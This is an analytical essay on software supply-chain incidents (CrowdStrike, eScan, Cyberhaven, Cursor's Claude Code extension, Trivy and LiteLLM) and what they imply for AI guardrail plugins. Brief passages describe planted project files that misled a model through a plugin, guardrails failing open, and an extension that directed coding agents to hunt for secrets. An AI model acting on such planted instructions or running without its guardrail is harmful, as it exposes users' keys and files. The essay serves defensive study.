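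Any of several checks could have prevented the crash. With a length check in the interpreter, the faulty rule might not have worked, but it would not have crashed the machine. Unlike such a check, staged release doesn't depend on anyone foreseeing the particular mistake. CrowdStrike now sends new rules to a small test group and then to successively larger groups. At each step it waits to collect data on how the machines are running, and it can withdraw the rules if something goes wrong.

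CrowdStrike's *One Year Later* (2025) described further changes. Customers can set different update schedules for test systems, ordinary workstations and critical machines, or pin their machines to a specific version of the rules. The sensor can also detect repeated crashes and automatically put the machine into safe mode. Customers who wait for others to try new rules go without the added protection in the meantime, and some customers still have to receive the rules first.

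Meyers told Congress that CrowdStrike now treats content updates as code, and that he did not believe this was an industry standard. Other vendors were at least discussing the problem. Microsoft's *Taking steps that drive resiliency and security for Windows customers* (2024) describes a summit at which it and other security companies compared their methods for releasing updates safely. (Microsoft also began work on ways for security products to do more outside the kernel.)

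### A malicious file on eScan's update server

CrowdStrike's staff wrote and released the file that crashed its customers' machines. In the eScan case, an outsider used the delivery system of the vendor, MicroWorld. According to MicroWorld's advisory, quoted in SecurityWeek's *eScan Antivirus Delivers Malware in Supply Chain Attack*, someone gained access to the configuration of a regional update server and placed a file among the updates there. For about two hours, eScan programs that used this server downloaded the file automatically. The advisory does not name the region, and The Hacker News (2026) reported that it was not known how the attackers got in.

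The file replaced Reload.exe, a genuine eScan program. According to Kaspersky's *Supply chain attack on eScan antivirus* (2026), other parts of eScan start Reload.exe as they run, so the antivirus launched the malware itself.

To keep eScan from receiving a repair, the malware then changed settings to cut it off from its update servers and deleted some of its files, including a remote support tool. It also excluded the main Windows and program folders from eScan's scans. Another component changed the date of the last update to the current date, so a user who looked at eScan's window would think that updates were still arriving. On Kaspersky's test machine, eScan's self-protection blocked one of these changes, but updates still failed, and the error window displayed a message that the operation had completed successfully.

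MicroWorld therefore couldn't repair these machines with another update. It wrote a utility that removed the malware and restored eScan's settings, which customers got from technical support. CrowdStrike had a similar problem by accident, since a computer that keeps crashing may not stay on long enough to download a corrected file. In both cases the harmful update damaged the client needed to install the fix, so a vendor needs a second way to reach its customers, and customers need a way to repair the machine that doesn't depend on the monitor.

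Staged release would probably have helped less against this attack than against CrowdStrike's mistake. An attacker who controls an update server may be able to skip the stages, and malware can behave differently on a test machine. The eScan malware checked for analysis tools and other security products, including Kaspersky's, and held back its later components if it found any. But it tampered with eScan before this check, so a tester could still have noticed that updates had stopped.

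Kaspersky considers attacks through antivirus updates very rare. It thinks this one was carefully prepared, because the attackers had to study how eScan's updater worked. It also thinks the damage could have been worse. The operating system gives security software a high level of trust, which the attackers could have used to install malware in the kernel. Instead, they used common techniques outside the kernel, and Kaspersky believes this made the attack easy to detect.

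### Where MicroWorld and Morphisec disagree

Morphisec, a security company whose customers included eScan users, published the first detailed account on January 29. MicroWorld confirmed the unauthorized access but called parts of the outside reporting false. It told SecurityWeek that it was working with legal counsel.

MicroWorld and Morphisec disagree about who found the attack first. MicroWorld says it detected the problem on January 20 through its own monitoring and customer reports. It said it isolated the affected servers within an hour and took its global update system offline for more than eight hours, according to Help Net Security's *eScan AV supply chain compromise* (2026). Morphisec also detected the malware on January 20 and, according to SecurityWeek, reported it to MicroWorld the next day. MicroWorld says Morphisec published its claims before making contact. The two companies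 may well have noticed the attack independently on the same day. MicroWorld's figures of one hour and two hours are compatible if the hour began when it detected the problem, some time after the first downloads.

Morphisec and MicroWorld also disagree about how customers got help. Morphisec said customers had to contact MicroWorld to get the repair, while MicroWorld says it contacted affected customers directly. Both could be true of different customers. Either way, affected users could not rely on eScan to warn them, because it displayed a false update date.

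The number of victims is uncertain. Morphisec says the attackers targeted all of its customers who ran eScan. MicroWorld says the incident affected a small subset of its own customers, but declines to give a count. Kaspersky found hundreds of machines with attempted infections, mostly in India, Bangladesh, Sri Lanka and the Philippines. The true total is probably higher, because Kaspersky counted only machines in its own data. Kaspersky's findings fit MicroWorld's account of a regional incident better than Morphisec's claim that malware spread "globally".

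The most important disagreement is about what the malware did next. MicroWorld says it has no evidence that the malware downloaded anything more, stole data or gave the attackers remote access. Morphisec described one component as a backdoor, and Kaspersky's analysis shows that the malware could fetch and run further programs from the attackers' servers. The public evidence does not show how often the attackers used this capability. Morphisec's advice to treat affected machines as compromised was sensible, because an antivirus program that malware has tampered with cannot reliably show what happened afterwards.

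The term "supply chain attack" fits the eScan incident because the malware reached customers through updates they trusted. MicroWorld objected to the term and called the event an "update infrastructure access incident". It also stressed that the product itself had no vulnerability, which is hard to accept because eScan ran a file whose signature was invalid.

### The signature on the eScan file

To sign a program, a publisher computes a hash of the file and uses a private key to turn the hash into a signature. A certificate attached to the file names the publisher and contains the matching public key, which anyone can use to check that the signature belongs to that exact file. The certificate and signature are public, so an attacker can copy them from a genuine program onto a malicious one. The malicious file then appears to come from the publisher, but the signature check fails.

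Early reports suggested that the eScan file had passed such a check. Infosecurity Magazine (2026), summarizing Morphisec's findings, wrote that the attackers had allegedly used a compromised eScan certificate to make the malware appear legitimate. It also repeated Morphisec's advice to stop trusting that certificate. Help Net Security simply described the file as signed.

Reports that give the result of a signature check lend less support to that view. Kaspersky calls the signature "fake, invalid". A security forum post by andytan, *eScan confirms update server breached to push malicious update* (2026), reproduces an article from the news site BleepingComputer. It says that the file carried what appeared to be eScan's certificate, but both Windows and VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many security tools, showed the signature as invalid. *When Security Software Becomes the Threat*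 (2026), by the security company Dream, links the file to an eScan certificate and says that it failed "in certain verification scenarios", but leaves the certificate's exact status open.

These accounts are consistent if the file displayed eScan's name and certificate but lacked a valid signature. They give little reason to think that the attackers had MicroWorld's private key, which would have let them make a valid signature. Dream's caution leaves some doubt about the certificate, but little about the result of an ordinary Windows check.

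Before installing the file, eScan should have checked that the signature matched the file's contents and that the signing key belonged to MicroWorld. If either check failed, it should have rejected the file and kept the old version. The parts of eScan that start Reload.exe could have repeated the check each time. The published accounts do not explain whether the updater skipped the check or ignored its result, but either way it had no effective protection against this file. The vendor also has to keep the private key off the update server, or an intruder who breaks into the server can use the key to sign malware.

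eScan had an earlier warning. Hackers with links to a North Korean group had intercepted its updates on their way to customers and replaced them with malware, as SecurityWeek's *North Korean Hackers Hijack Antivirus Updates for Malware Delivery* reported from research by the antivirus company Avast. eScan told Avast that it had fixed the problem and strengthened its update mechanism. In its own statement, eScan dates the incident to 2018–19 and says that it stopped distributing updates through a partner's network and advised customers to use HTTPS "wherever possible".

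HTTPS encrypts the connection and confirms that the client has reached the right server. This makes interception much harder but doesn't help when the right server sends the wrong file, as happened in 2026. A signature on the file protects against both problems if the client enforces it. Because a signature only confirms who made an update, it would not have stopped the faulty rules that CrowdStrike itself released. The vendor still has to test whether an update works.

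### Data updates and code updates

Vendors usually distinguish code updates, which replace parts of a program, from data updates, which give the existing program new information. CrowdStrike's preliminary review correctly says that Rapid Response Content "is not code or a kernel driver", but that distinction is a poor guide to the risk. The July file determined which value a program in the kernel would read next, so changing the data changed what the kernel code did.

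The distinction also weakened the testing of the code. CrowdStrike puts each new sensor version through Microsoft's certification program for Windows drivers, and the tests use the rule files current at the time. Later rule files run inside the certified driver without having been part of the certification. Up to a dozen new files arrive each day, so the combination on a customer's machine soon differs from the one that passed.

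Data can also do harm without crashing anything. The eScan malware added the main system folders to the scanner's list of exceptions, which made the scanner skip them without needing to alter its code. A scanner that follows such a list is working as designed, and the list contains no malicious program for another tool to find. The damage a data update can do depends on what the program that reads it can do and how much of its behavior the data controls.

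A guardrail plugin depends on data in the same way. Its rules may be a list of forbidden patterns, a list of commands that are always allowed, or a policy in plain language. If a pattern matches too much, the plugin can block nearly everything the agent tries. If an exception is too broad, dangerous actions get through while the plugin still appears to be active. If a malformed file crashes the check, a harness that fails open lets the agent run without the guardrail, perhaps without the user noticing, and one that fails closed stops the agent. A vendor that sent such a file to all its users at once could halt all their agents, much as CrowdStrike's update halted its customers' computers.

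The line between data and code is even less clear when a language model reads the rules. A sentence in a policy file can change what the model does next, and the agent then acts with the user's permissions. The planted files that misled the model through Hookify read like ordinary project conventions, not program code. The security-guidance plugin does not let project rules turn off its built-in checks. The same limit would also be useful for rules that come from a vendor, because a bad update could then cause false alarms but could not turn off the basic protection.

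Pins have a similar gap, because a commit hash fixes only the code and rules stored in a plugin's own directory, not the rules that the plugin downloads from a server after installation. A user who pins a plugin that downloads rules is in the same position as the CrowdStrike customers who kept their sensors two versions behind, because the vendor can still change what the plugin does on every machine at once. To close the gap, the vendor would have to sign the downloaded rules, release them in stages and let users pin them too.

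## Hijacked extensions: Cyberhaven in 2024 and Claude Code in Cursor's marketplace in 2026

CrowdStrike and MicroWorld delivered updates through their own systems. Browser and editor extensions usually reach users through a store that another company runs, so an attacker can target either the publisher's account or the store's copy. On December 24, 2024, an attacker tricked an employee of Cyberhaven, a data security company, into granting permission to publish its Chrome extension, and then released a version that stole login sessions. On October 29, 2026, an attacker put altered copies of Anthropic's Claude Code extension into the marketplace of Cursor, an AI code editor, without using Anthropic's account. The Claude Code extension is an agent tool, not a guardrail, but guardrail plugins reach users through similar marketplaces.

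### How an extension store works

To distribute a Chrome extension, a developer opens a publisher account at Google's Chrome Web Store and uploads a package of web-page code. The package includes a manifest, a file that lists the permissions the extension needs. Google reviews the package and lists it if it passes. The developer uploads updates the same way, and after Google reviews them, browsers that already have the extension install them without asking the user.

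The user therefore decides once, at installation, and that decision covers every later version. Koi's *When Chrome Extensions Turn Against Us* warns that each version could be entirely different from the last, even when the developer is trustworthy. When an update is uploaded from a valid account, the store has only the package's contents to judge whether the developer sent it.

### A permission granted on a real Google page

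The attacker emailed Cyberhaven's public support address. According to TechTarget's *Dozens of Chrome extensions hacked in threat campaign*, the attacker posed as Google and warned that the store might remove the company's extension. The link in the email led to a genuine Google page, where an employee granted an application called "Privacy Policy Extension" access to their account.

That page is part of OAuth, a standard that lets a user give an outside application limited access to an account without sharing the password. Cyberhaven (2024) reports that the employee's account had multi-factor authentication (MFA) and Google's Advanced Protection, but the employee received no MFA prompt. MFA protects the login, and the employee was probably already logged in. Checking the web address, the usual advice against phishing, would not have helped either, because the page was on google.com.

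Cyberhaven's chief executive wrote in *Cyberhaven's Chrome extension security incident and what we're doing about it* (Ting, 2024) that the attack compromised an employee's "credentials" for the store. According to the company's analysis, however, the employee's Google credentials were not compromised. Both statements are true if Ting's "credentials" means the access that the employee granted to the application, which the attacker could use without the password.

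With that access, the attacker took a clean copy of the extension, added code and uploaded it as version 24.10.4. The modified extension passed Google's review within about a day of the phishing attack. The added code fetched a list of target websites from the attacker's server and collected session data when a logged-in user visited one of them. Session data includes the cookies that websites use to recognize logged-in users. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Ongoing Campaign Targeting Chrome Browser Extensions* (2024) warned that anyone who steals these cookies can impersonate the user without a username or password.

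On the machines that Cyberhaven examined, the malicious code targeted Facebook, and the company concluded that the attacker wanted accounts that buy advertising. Ting's statement also mentioned AI platforms. Three weeks later, Cyberhaven's *Additional data recently discovered via telemetry gathered by our 24.10.6 extension* (2025) reported a target list with ChatGPT addresses on 0.0002% of affected machines. That is about one machine even if the attack reached every user, and the same list prevented the code from sending any data. Cyberhaven therefore found that only Facebook data had been stolen. But the target list came from the attacker's server, so the attacker could have chosen other websites without publishing another version of the extension.

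### How long the malicious version was active

Cyberhaven's two statements of December 27 give most of the timeline.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| December 24 | The employee authorizes the attacker's application |
| December 25, 01:32 | The malicious code becomes active |
| December 25, 23:54 | Cyberhaven detects the attack |
| December 26, by 00:54 | Cyberhaven removes the package from the store |
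| December 26, 02:50 | The malicious code is no longer active |
| December 26, 10:09 | Cyberhaven notifies affected customers |

The code was active for 25 hours and 18 minutes. SecurityWeek reported that the version was available for just over 24 hours. The Record's *Cyber startup employee hacked to distribute malicious Chrome extension* reported over 30 hours, and Mitchell (2024), in *SquareX reveals critical breach of Cyberhaven extension*, cited a figure of 30 hours from SquareX, a browser security company. Neither article gives a start or end time. Almost 33 hours passed between the first malicious activity and the notice to customers, so the longer figures may include some of the time before customers knew, but this is a guess. The 25-hour figure is better supported because it is based on stated times.

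The malicious code stayed active for about two more hours after the package was removed, presumably because browsers kept running the installed copy until the clean version, 24.10.5, replaced it. The clean version arrived through the same automatic updates as the malicious one. Unlike the eScan malware, the altered extension had not blocked the updates that would repair it.

The number of people the attack reached is less clear. SiliconANGLE's *Hackers compromise Chrome extensions with 400,000+ users* (2024) and most other reports give about 400,000, the number of users in the store's listing. Koi wrote that the update went to nearly all of them. Cyberhaven said it reached "a portion of our customer base", because only browsers that updated during the window received it. Cyberhaven's account is more plausible, since the window fell almost entirely on Christmas Day, when many office computers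 would have been off. The company has not published a count.

Some customers later told Cyberhaven that its warning emails had not arrived, had gone to spam or had reached the wrong people. The available advice also conflicted. Singapore's agency told users to uninstall the affected extensions, but Cyberhaven, according to The Record, asked customers not to because removal would destroy evidence. Uninstalling suits an individual who only wants to be safe, while a company with investigators can keep the extension as evidence if it has already installed the clean update.

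### The other extensions in the campaign

Cyberhaven was one of many victims. Early reports counted 16 extensions with about 600,000 users. On December 30, Singapore's agency named 25. By January 2, the UAE Cyber Security Council (2025) put the total at 36 or more, with about 2.6 million users. Cyberhaven's *Final analysis* (2025) cites an investigation by the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton, which found over 30 other "potentially compromised" extensions and more than 2.6 million users in all. The best available figure is about 35 other extensions, though some of those cases are suspected rather than confirmed, and the user numbers again count everyone who used the extensions, not only those whose data was stolen.

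SecurityWeek counted at least 29 extensions over a year and a half. Most reports give a shorter period, and the difference may come from an extension called Reader Mode. John Tuckner, founder of the extension security company Secure Annex, found that Reader Mode had also been part of a separate campaign since at least April 2023, apparently through a code library that paid developers to collect data about users' browsing. The phishing campaign goes back to May 2024.

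Tuckner's list of 20 hijacked extensions, which the blog Kowatek reproduces, gives dates for each one. Cyberhaven's extension had the most users and was compromised for one of the shortest periods. An AI assistant extension on the list carried malicious code from May 31 to October 25, 2024, and another carried it from July 17 until at least the end of the year. Google's review and later checks evidently missed this code for months. Cyberhaven discovered the compromise of its own extension within a day, probably because it had a security team.

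### Why a data guard has a thief's permissions

Cyberhaven's extension is a data-loss prevention tool, meaning it helps keep company data from leaving through channels such as file uploads or pasted text. It has to monitor every website, because an employee could paste a customer list into any of them.

Gerste's *Beware the Cookie Monster* lists the genuine extension's permissions, including access to cookies, downloads, open tabs and web requests, and the ability to run scripts on every website. These scripts started before the page's own code, watched for uploads and clipboard use, and reported them to Cyberhaven's program on the computer. On GitHub, Reddit and Notion, the extension also read a cookie to find out which account the employee was using.

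Theft requires the same access, since a program that reads a cookie to identify an account can also copy the cookie, and a program that inspects an upload can keep the file. These permissions control what the extension can read but do little to control where it sends the data. Because the genuine version could already read cookies and contact any website, the attacker could send session data to a new server without asking users for more permissions. Reviewers also had less reason to be suspicious, since the product normally collects user data and sends it elsewhere. Chrome offers a narrower method for extensions that only block requests from a fixed list, but a tool that judges the content of an upload has to read it.

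The extension's wide permissions had already caused a separate problem. Gerste, a researcher at the code-analysis company Sonar, found that the extension handed over cookies without checking that they belonged to the page making the request. A malicious page could therefore use the extension as a confused deputy to get other websites' cookies. Sonar reported the flaw on October 8, 2024, and Cyberhaven fixed it a month later by limiting pages to their own cookies and avoiding cookies where it could. The fix came more than six weeks before the December hijack, although the overview of Gerste's article treats the flaw and the hijack as one event.

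A guardrail plugin that searches an agent's tool calls for leaked passwords has the same problem, because it must be able to recognize passwords.

### The altered Claude Code extension

Cursor's editor accepts extensions written for VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, and offers them in its own marketplace. The packages come from Open VSX, a public registry that the Eclipse Foundation runs, according to Koi's *A single inherited config file put millions of developers at risk*. Cursor keeps copies in a cache and sends those to users.

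According to Cursor's *Security notice*, an altered version of the Claude Code extension was available for just over 11 hours on October 29, 2026, from about 2:27 a.m. to 1:35 p.m. Pacific time. Up to 5,000 users may have received it. The altered version collected details about the computer, such as the user's name and the names of environment variables, and tried to install a backdoor that would let the attacker log in remotely.

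The next day, Phorion, which makes Mac security software, published an independent analysis, *Official Claude Code Extension Compromise* (Hall, 2026). It explains that the malicious code ran as soon as the editor loaded the extension, before the extension's normal functions started and without any action by the user. Editor extensions have the permissions of the editor and the person running it, so this one could immediately reach the user's source code and other local files, whereas Cyberhaven's could reach data in the browser.

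Mistakes in the malware limited the damage. It usually failed to turn on the computer's remote-login service, because doing so requires administrator rights. Cursor concluded that on most machines the attacker "could not have logged in". That seems too reassuring for users who had already turned the service on, because Hall found that the backdoor would work on their machines. Even where the backdoor failed, the malware sent details of the computer to the attacker and left scripts that kept running after the user uninstalled the extension. Cursor published repair scripts and had the hosting provider shut down the attacker's server.

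In its first notice, Cursor named only version 2.1.313 and said there was no evidence that other versions were affected. At 11:30 the next morning, it published an update, also released in Japanese as *セキュリティに関するお知らせ*, that added version 2.1.312 and said that only the Windows and macOS builds were affected. Cursor also reassigned the Windows hash first listed for 2.1.313 to 2.1.312 and removed the original macOS hash. A company that searched only for the two original hashes on the first day could have missed altered copies of 2.1.313, though checking for the other signs of infection listed in the first notice would have found them.

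### From a supplier's key to the marketplace's cache

Two weeks later, Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident* traced the attack to Fireworks AI, a company that trained and ran models for Cursor. Cursor had given Fireworks a key to a store of coding agent traces, records of what an agent did during a session. According to Cursor, Fireworks exposed the key, and an attacker used it to copy the traces. Some contained passwords or keys that Cursor had failed to remove. The attacker used these to get into several of Cursor's internal tools and found a credential there that allowed changes to the marketplace's cache.

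Le Monde Informatique's *Cursor : une clé volée chez Fireworks AI à l'origine d'une cyberattaque* (2026) attributes the access to internal systems to the Fireworks key. But Cursor says that key could only read the traces, and that secrets in the traces gave access to everything else. Less than 0.01% of customers had such secrets exposed, but a few secrets were enough to give that access. A guardrail plugin that logs every tool call creates a similar store of secrets.

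Cursor's numbered account lists the discovery of the intruder before the appearance of the altered extension, but gives no date for the discovery. If the events happened in that order, the company was already replacing credentials when the attacker used one that still worked.

The attacker placed the altered copies directly in the cache. Cursor says that Open VSX never held them and that Anthropic did not publish them. *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026) repeats a statement from the news site The Register in which an Anthropic employee said the versions on the company's official channels were fine. Cursor's account supports that statement. Hall had called the event a compromise of the "official" extension and reported that version 2.1.313 was also removed from npm and VS Code's registry. The removals may have been a precaution or a sign of a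 wider problem, but no published evidence shows malware in the npm or VS Code copies.

### Which checks would have caught each attack

Cyberhaven lost control of the publishing rights for its extension, so the store distributed a malicious original without altering it. In Cursor's marketplace, the problem was in the distributor's copy of a sound original.

| Check | Cyberhaven's extension | Claude Code extension in Cursor |
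|---|---|---|
| The publisher's security team approves outside applications before staff can authorize them | Would probably have stopped the attack | No effect |
| The publisher gets an alert for each new release | Could have shortened the exposure | No alert, because Anthropic released nothing |
| The store reviews uploads | The malicious version passed | The altered copies never went through an upload |
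| The distributor compares its copies with the registry's originals | No difference to find | Would have revealed the change |
| The client checks a signature made with a key kept outside the store account | Would have rejected the version | Would have rejected the copies |
| The user pins a version number | Would have kept the older, clean version | No protection for anyone who downloaded 2.1.312 or 2.1.313 that day |
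| The user pins the hash of a clean copy | Would have kept the clean version | Would have rejected the copies |

Cyberhaven adopted the checks on applications and releases soon after the attack. Its staff now need the security team's approval to authorize outside applications. The store sends release notices to individual users, so the company now forwards them to its security team as well. It also removed developers' permanent access to the store and left publishing to its automated build system, with an emergency account that the security team controls. Cyberhaven took more than 22 hours to detect the attack, so even a slow response to an alert could have been an improvement, although staff might have missed one because the release went live on Christmas Eve in the United States.

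Cursor replaced its credentials, confirmed that every other extension in the marketplace was authentic, and rebuilt the store. That kind of comparison takes little enough compute to run continuously, and the person running it only needs to see whether two hashes differ, not understand the code. It must run somewhere that the cache's credentials don't give access to, or an attacker who has them could change the result along with the file.

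A publisher's signature protects against both attacks because an attacker who controls the store account or the cache still can't produce one. Cyberhaven complained in January 2025 that the Chrome Web Store did not allow it to sign its extension. It planned to host the extension on its own servers, have its program on the customer's computer check the extension's integrity, and later release updates gradually. Self-hosting would give the company more control but would also make its server the target, as MicroWorld's was in the eScan attack, so the integrity check would matter more than the change of host.

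Koi recommends pinning approved versions, and sells a product that does so. Pinning the version number would have protected Cyberhaven's customers, because the attacker had to publish a new version. It fails when someone replaces the contents of an existing version, as the attacker did in Cursor's cache. Pinning a hash works in both cases if the user records the hash from a clean copy. Someone who took the hash from Cursor's marketplace on the morning of October 29 would have pinned the malware. Waiting before installing new versions would also have helped Cyberhaven's customers, but it delays security fixes.

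Pinning a guardrail plugin to a commit hash in a marketplace's catalogue can give it the same protection, but only until the marketplace's owner approves the next hash. If the owner accepts new commits automatically, an attacker who hijacks the author's account can again reach every user.

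## From a vulnerability scanner to a guardrail library: the 2026 supply-chain campaign

Trivy is an open-source scanner from Aqua Security that searches software for known vulnerabilities. Many developers run it automatically with every build. On March 19, 2026, attackers used stolen Aqua credentials to change the code behind dozens of existing Trivy version labels. Developers who relied on those labels to keep the same version received malware that collected passwords and keys. Pinning a commit hash would have protected most of them.

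One victim was LiteLLM, a widely used Python library for calling language models. Five days later, attackers used its stolen publishing credentials to release two malicious versions. On May 11, an attacker with a stolen access token published a malicious version of guardrails-ai, a library that checks a language model's inputs and outputs.

Researchers link the March attacks to a group called TeamPCP. Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) reports that the malware carried the group's name. Aqua says this could be a false flag but considers the attribution plausible because the tools and targets resemble those in TeamPCP's earlier work. In August, Australian police charged two men with a combined 14 offences and alleged that both were "principal participants" in the group (Martin, 2026, *Australia charges two men for TeamPCP supply-chain hacking spree*). Some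 of the businesses hit were later extorted, according to an FBI advisory cited in *Australian police arrest two men accused of widespread open-source software hacking* (Vicens, 2026).

### The first theft and the incomplete repair

In late February, attackers exploited a misconfiguration in Trivy's use of GitHub Actions, GitHub's service for automating tasks such as tests and releases. They stole an access token with broad permissions, which let them into the automation that publishes Trivy. StepSecurity's *Trivy Compromised a Second Time* (2026) dates the resulting takeover of the code repository to February 28.

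The Trivy team disclosed the incident on March 1 and replaced its credentials, but Aqua later found that the team had missed some, so the attackers still had credentials that worked. GitHub's *Trivy ecosystem supply chain was briefly compromised* (2026) adds a possible explanation. The team took a few days to replace the credentials and did not revoke all the old ones at once, so someone with a token that still worked could have used it to read the new secrets as the team created them.

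If that is what happened, the order of the steps mattered as much as completing them all. It is safer to revoke every old credential first and then create new ones from an account the attacker never reached. But this stops releases and automated tests until the new credentials are in place, which may be why teams prefer to replace them one at a time.

The same problem returned after the March 19 attack. On March 22, while an outside response company was joining the investigation, the attacker published two malicious Trivy images on Docker Hub, a registry for packaged software. The attacker used separate stolen Docker Hub credentials, so securing the GitHub accounts did not prevent this. The images were available for about ten hours. Someone also made internal Aqua repositories public that day, and Aqua concluded that the attacker had regained access after the first containment effort.

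### The takeover on March 19

The main attack began at about 17:43 UTC. The attackers used a compromised service account to start Trivy's release automation, which published a malicious version, 0.69.4, through the project's usual channels. They also took over trivy-action, which runs a scan, and setup-trivy, which installs the scanner. Both are GitHub Actions, reusable steps that developers add to their automated builds. The attackers pointed 76 of trivy-action's 77 version tags and all seven of setup-trivy's to malicious code.

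According to GitHub, the malicious Trivy release was available for about three hours, setup-trivy for four and trivy-action for 12. Aqua writes that its team "identified and contained the attack" at about 20:38 UTC. That time seems too early for containment, since Aqua's list of affected components shows trivy-action exposed until about 05:40 the next morning, nine hours later.

The malicious version of trivy-action collected secrets before running the normal scan, so developers saw the results they expected and had no reason to look further.

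According to some reports, attackers also hijacked Trivy's extension for code editors, and the altered version started AI coding agents already on developers' machines and had them search for secrets. Aqua and GitHub do not list an editor extension among the components affected in March, so if the reports are right, this was probably a separate compromise. The method is plausible because a coding agent often has permission to read its user's files, and its searches can look like ordinary work. An extension with the user's permissions could read those files without an agent, so using one would mainly make the search more convenient and less conspicuous.

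### Tags that move and hashes that do not

A developer who adds trivy-action to a build has to specify a version, and most use a tag, such as 0.34.0. A tag is a label that points to a commit, and anyone with sufficient write access to the repository can move it to a different commit. The next build then fetches the new code, even though the developer's configuration hasn't changed.

An attacker cannot redirect a commit hash in this way, because changing a file produces a different hash. A build pinned to the old hash still gets the old code, provided the client checks what it receives.

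The attackers also made the new commits look old by copying the author names, dates and messages from the original commits. Aqua Security lists some signs of the forgery, such as that the copies lacked the GitHub signature the originals carried, and that a commit dated 2021 could directly follow one dated March 2026. Someone who examined the history would have noticed, but few people do this for a version they have used for years.

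What a build received on March 19 depended on how its configuration referred to Trivy.

| What the configuration named | What the build received during the attack |
|---|---|
| A trivy-action tag from 0.0.1 to 0.34.2 | Malicious code |
| The trivy-action tag 0.35.0 | Clean code |
| A trivy-action commit hash from after April 9, 2025 | Clean code |
| An older trivy-action commit hash | A clean trivy-action, which could then fetch a malicious setup-trivy |
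| The latest version of Trivy itself | Malicious version 0.69.4, for about three hours |
| A Trivy image by the hash of its contents | Clean code |

Pinning trivy-action to the older commit hashes failed because those versions called setup-trivy by a tag. The hash fixed trivy-action's own code, but that code still fetched whatever the tag pointed to. Pinning the security-guidance plugin would leave the same gap, because the pin alone would not fix which version of the Agent SDK the plugin downloads.

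GitHub and Aqua offer two explanations for why the attackers did not replace tag 0.35.0, and both could be true. GitHub credits its immutable releases feature, which locks a release after publication. Aqua had turned it on for trivy-action on March 4. Aqua also mentions this feature, but elsewhere writes that the tag already pointed to the commit on which the attackers based their malicious versions, so replacing it would have been awkward and might have drawn attention to the newest release.

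GitHub also displayed an "Immutable" badge beside the tags that the attackers had moved. Aqua Security suspects that the attackers locked the malicious versions on purpose. Because of the lock, Aqua could not reuse the old tag names and had to publish replacements with a "v" in front. The badge means that a release can no longer change, but it doesn't show that the locked contents came from the publisher. Aqua therefore recommends full commit hashes as the only reliable protection.

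### Why a scanner could read publishing keys

Companies usually build software with an automated pipeline, often called CI/CD (continuous integration and continuous delivery). After a developer changes the code, the pipeline copies it to a temporary machine, tests and scans it, and may then publish the result. Several of these steps need credentials, for example to read private code, upload a package or change a server in the cloud. A vulnerability scanner mostly needs to read the code, but if it runs on the same machine as the other steps, it can often read their credentials too.

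Pipelines commonly supply credentials as environment variables, which are named values that a program receives when it starts and normally passes on to every program it starts. The Trivy malware collected these variables and searched more than 50 places where developers' tools store keys. On machines that GitHub hosts, it also read secrets from the memory of the program that runs the build, which was possible because programs on those machines can get administrator rights without a password. Removing a variable from the scanner's own step would probably not have protected the secret there, because it would have had to be absent from the whole machine.

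LiteLLM's pipeline had this weakness. *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026) explains that all its steps shared one environment. The pipeline kept long-lived credentials for publishing LiteLLM in environment variables, and its configuration did not pin Trivy. LiteLLM currently believes that a compromised copy of Trivy read the credentials during a security scan.

Pinning Trivy to a clean version would have prevented this theft, but separating the scan from the publishing step would have protected the publishing credentials from any malicious scanner, even an undetected one. LiteLLM has since planned separate environments for unit tests, integration tests, security scans and publishing. Guardrail hooks rarely run in an environment separate from the user's cloud keys.

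### The two LiteLLM releases

LiteLLM gives programs one interface to many language models. It can also run as an AI gateway, a server that passes requests to several model providers and holds the keys for them. An attacker who gets into a gateway may therefore obtain a company's keys for all of its model providers. The gateway can also apply guardrails to requests, a feature that had a separate flaw.

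On March 24 at 10:39 UTC, LiteLLM version 1.82.7 appeared on PyPI, the main public registry for Python packages, and version 1.82.8 followed soon after. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that the attacker apparently uploaded both directly to PyPI, bypassing the project's official release process. The source code on GitHub stayed clean, so reviewing it would have found nothing, but comparing it with the package would have revealed the change. LiteLLM later made this comparison for its releases from 1.78.0 to 1.82.6.

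The first malicious version carried its code in the gateway part of LiteLLM. The second also added a file that Python runs every time it starts. NHS Digital (2026) warned that the code in this file ran even if no program used LiteLLM. Many users had not chosen LiteLLM themselves. According to the threat intelligence company SOCRadar (2026), it could arrive as a dependency of agent frameworks and other tools, such as CrewAI and MLflow.

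A bug in the malware led to its discovery. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* describes a user whose computer ran out of memory shortly after Python started, because the malicious code kept launching new copies of itself. He traced the problem to LiteLLM and published his findings. Without the bug, the malware could have stayed on PyPI much longer.

People who used LiteLLM's official Docker image were safe because that image pins its dependencies. Pinning a version number also protected users of the Python package, since the attacker published new versions instead of changing an old one. The same kind of pin had failed to protect trivy-action users five days earlier.

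*Trivy ecosystem supply chain briefly compromised* (CVE, 2026), the record for the campaign, covers Trivy, LiteLLM and telnyx, another Python package that attackers compromised with a stolen token. CISA added the CVE to its catalogue of exploited flaws on March 26. Anyone who had run a malicious version had to install a clean one and replace every secret the malicious version could have read.

### How long the LiteLLM releases were available

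Published figures for the exposure window range from 40 minutes to more than five hours.

| Figure | What it is based on |
|---|---|
| About 40 minutes | LiteLLM's estimate of the time from 10:39 UTC until PyPI quarantined the packages |
| 2 hours 32 minutes | PyPI's measurement of the time from upload to quarantine |
| About 3 hours | NHS Digital's times for upload, 10:39 UTC, and quarantine, 13:38 UTC |
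| More than 5 hours | LiteLLM's advice to check every installation between 10:39 and 16:00 UTC |

The longest figure, five hours, differs from the others because it runs until the packages were deleted. Dholakia and Jaff write that LiteLLM and PyPI had deleted them by 16:00 UTC. PyPI's quarantine stops people from installing a package even before it is deleted, so five hours is a cautious range for people checking their own systems.

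The other three all describe the time from upload to quarantine, so they cannot all be right. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) is the best source because PyPI runs the registry and carried out the quarantine. It gives 1 hour 19 minutes from the upload to the first report and another 1 hour 12 minutes until the quarantine. These add up to its stated total, apart from a minute of rounding.

The download numbers also support the longer time. PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions and puts LiteLLM's normal traffic at 15 to 20 million installations a week, or roughly 1,500 to 2,000 a minute. At that rate, all versions combined would be installed at most about 80,000 times in 40 minutes, which is fewer than the downloads of the malicious versions alone. Over two and a half hours, 119,000 downloads would be a little under half of normal traffic, which is consistent with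 PyPI's estimate that 40 to 50% of installations did not pin a version.

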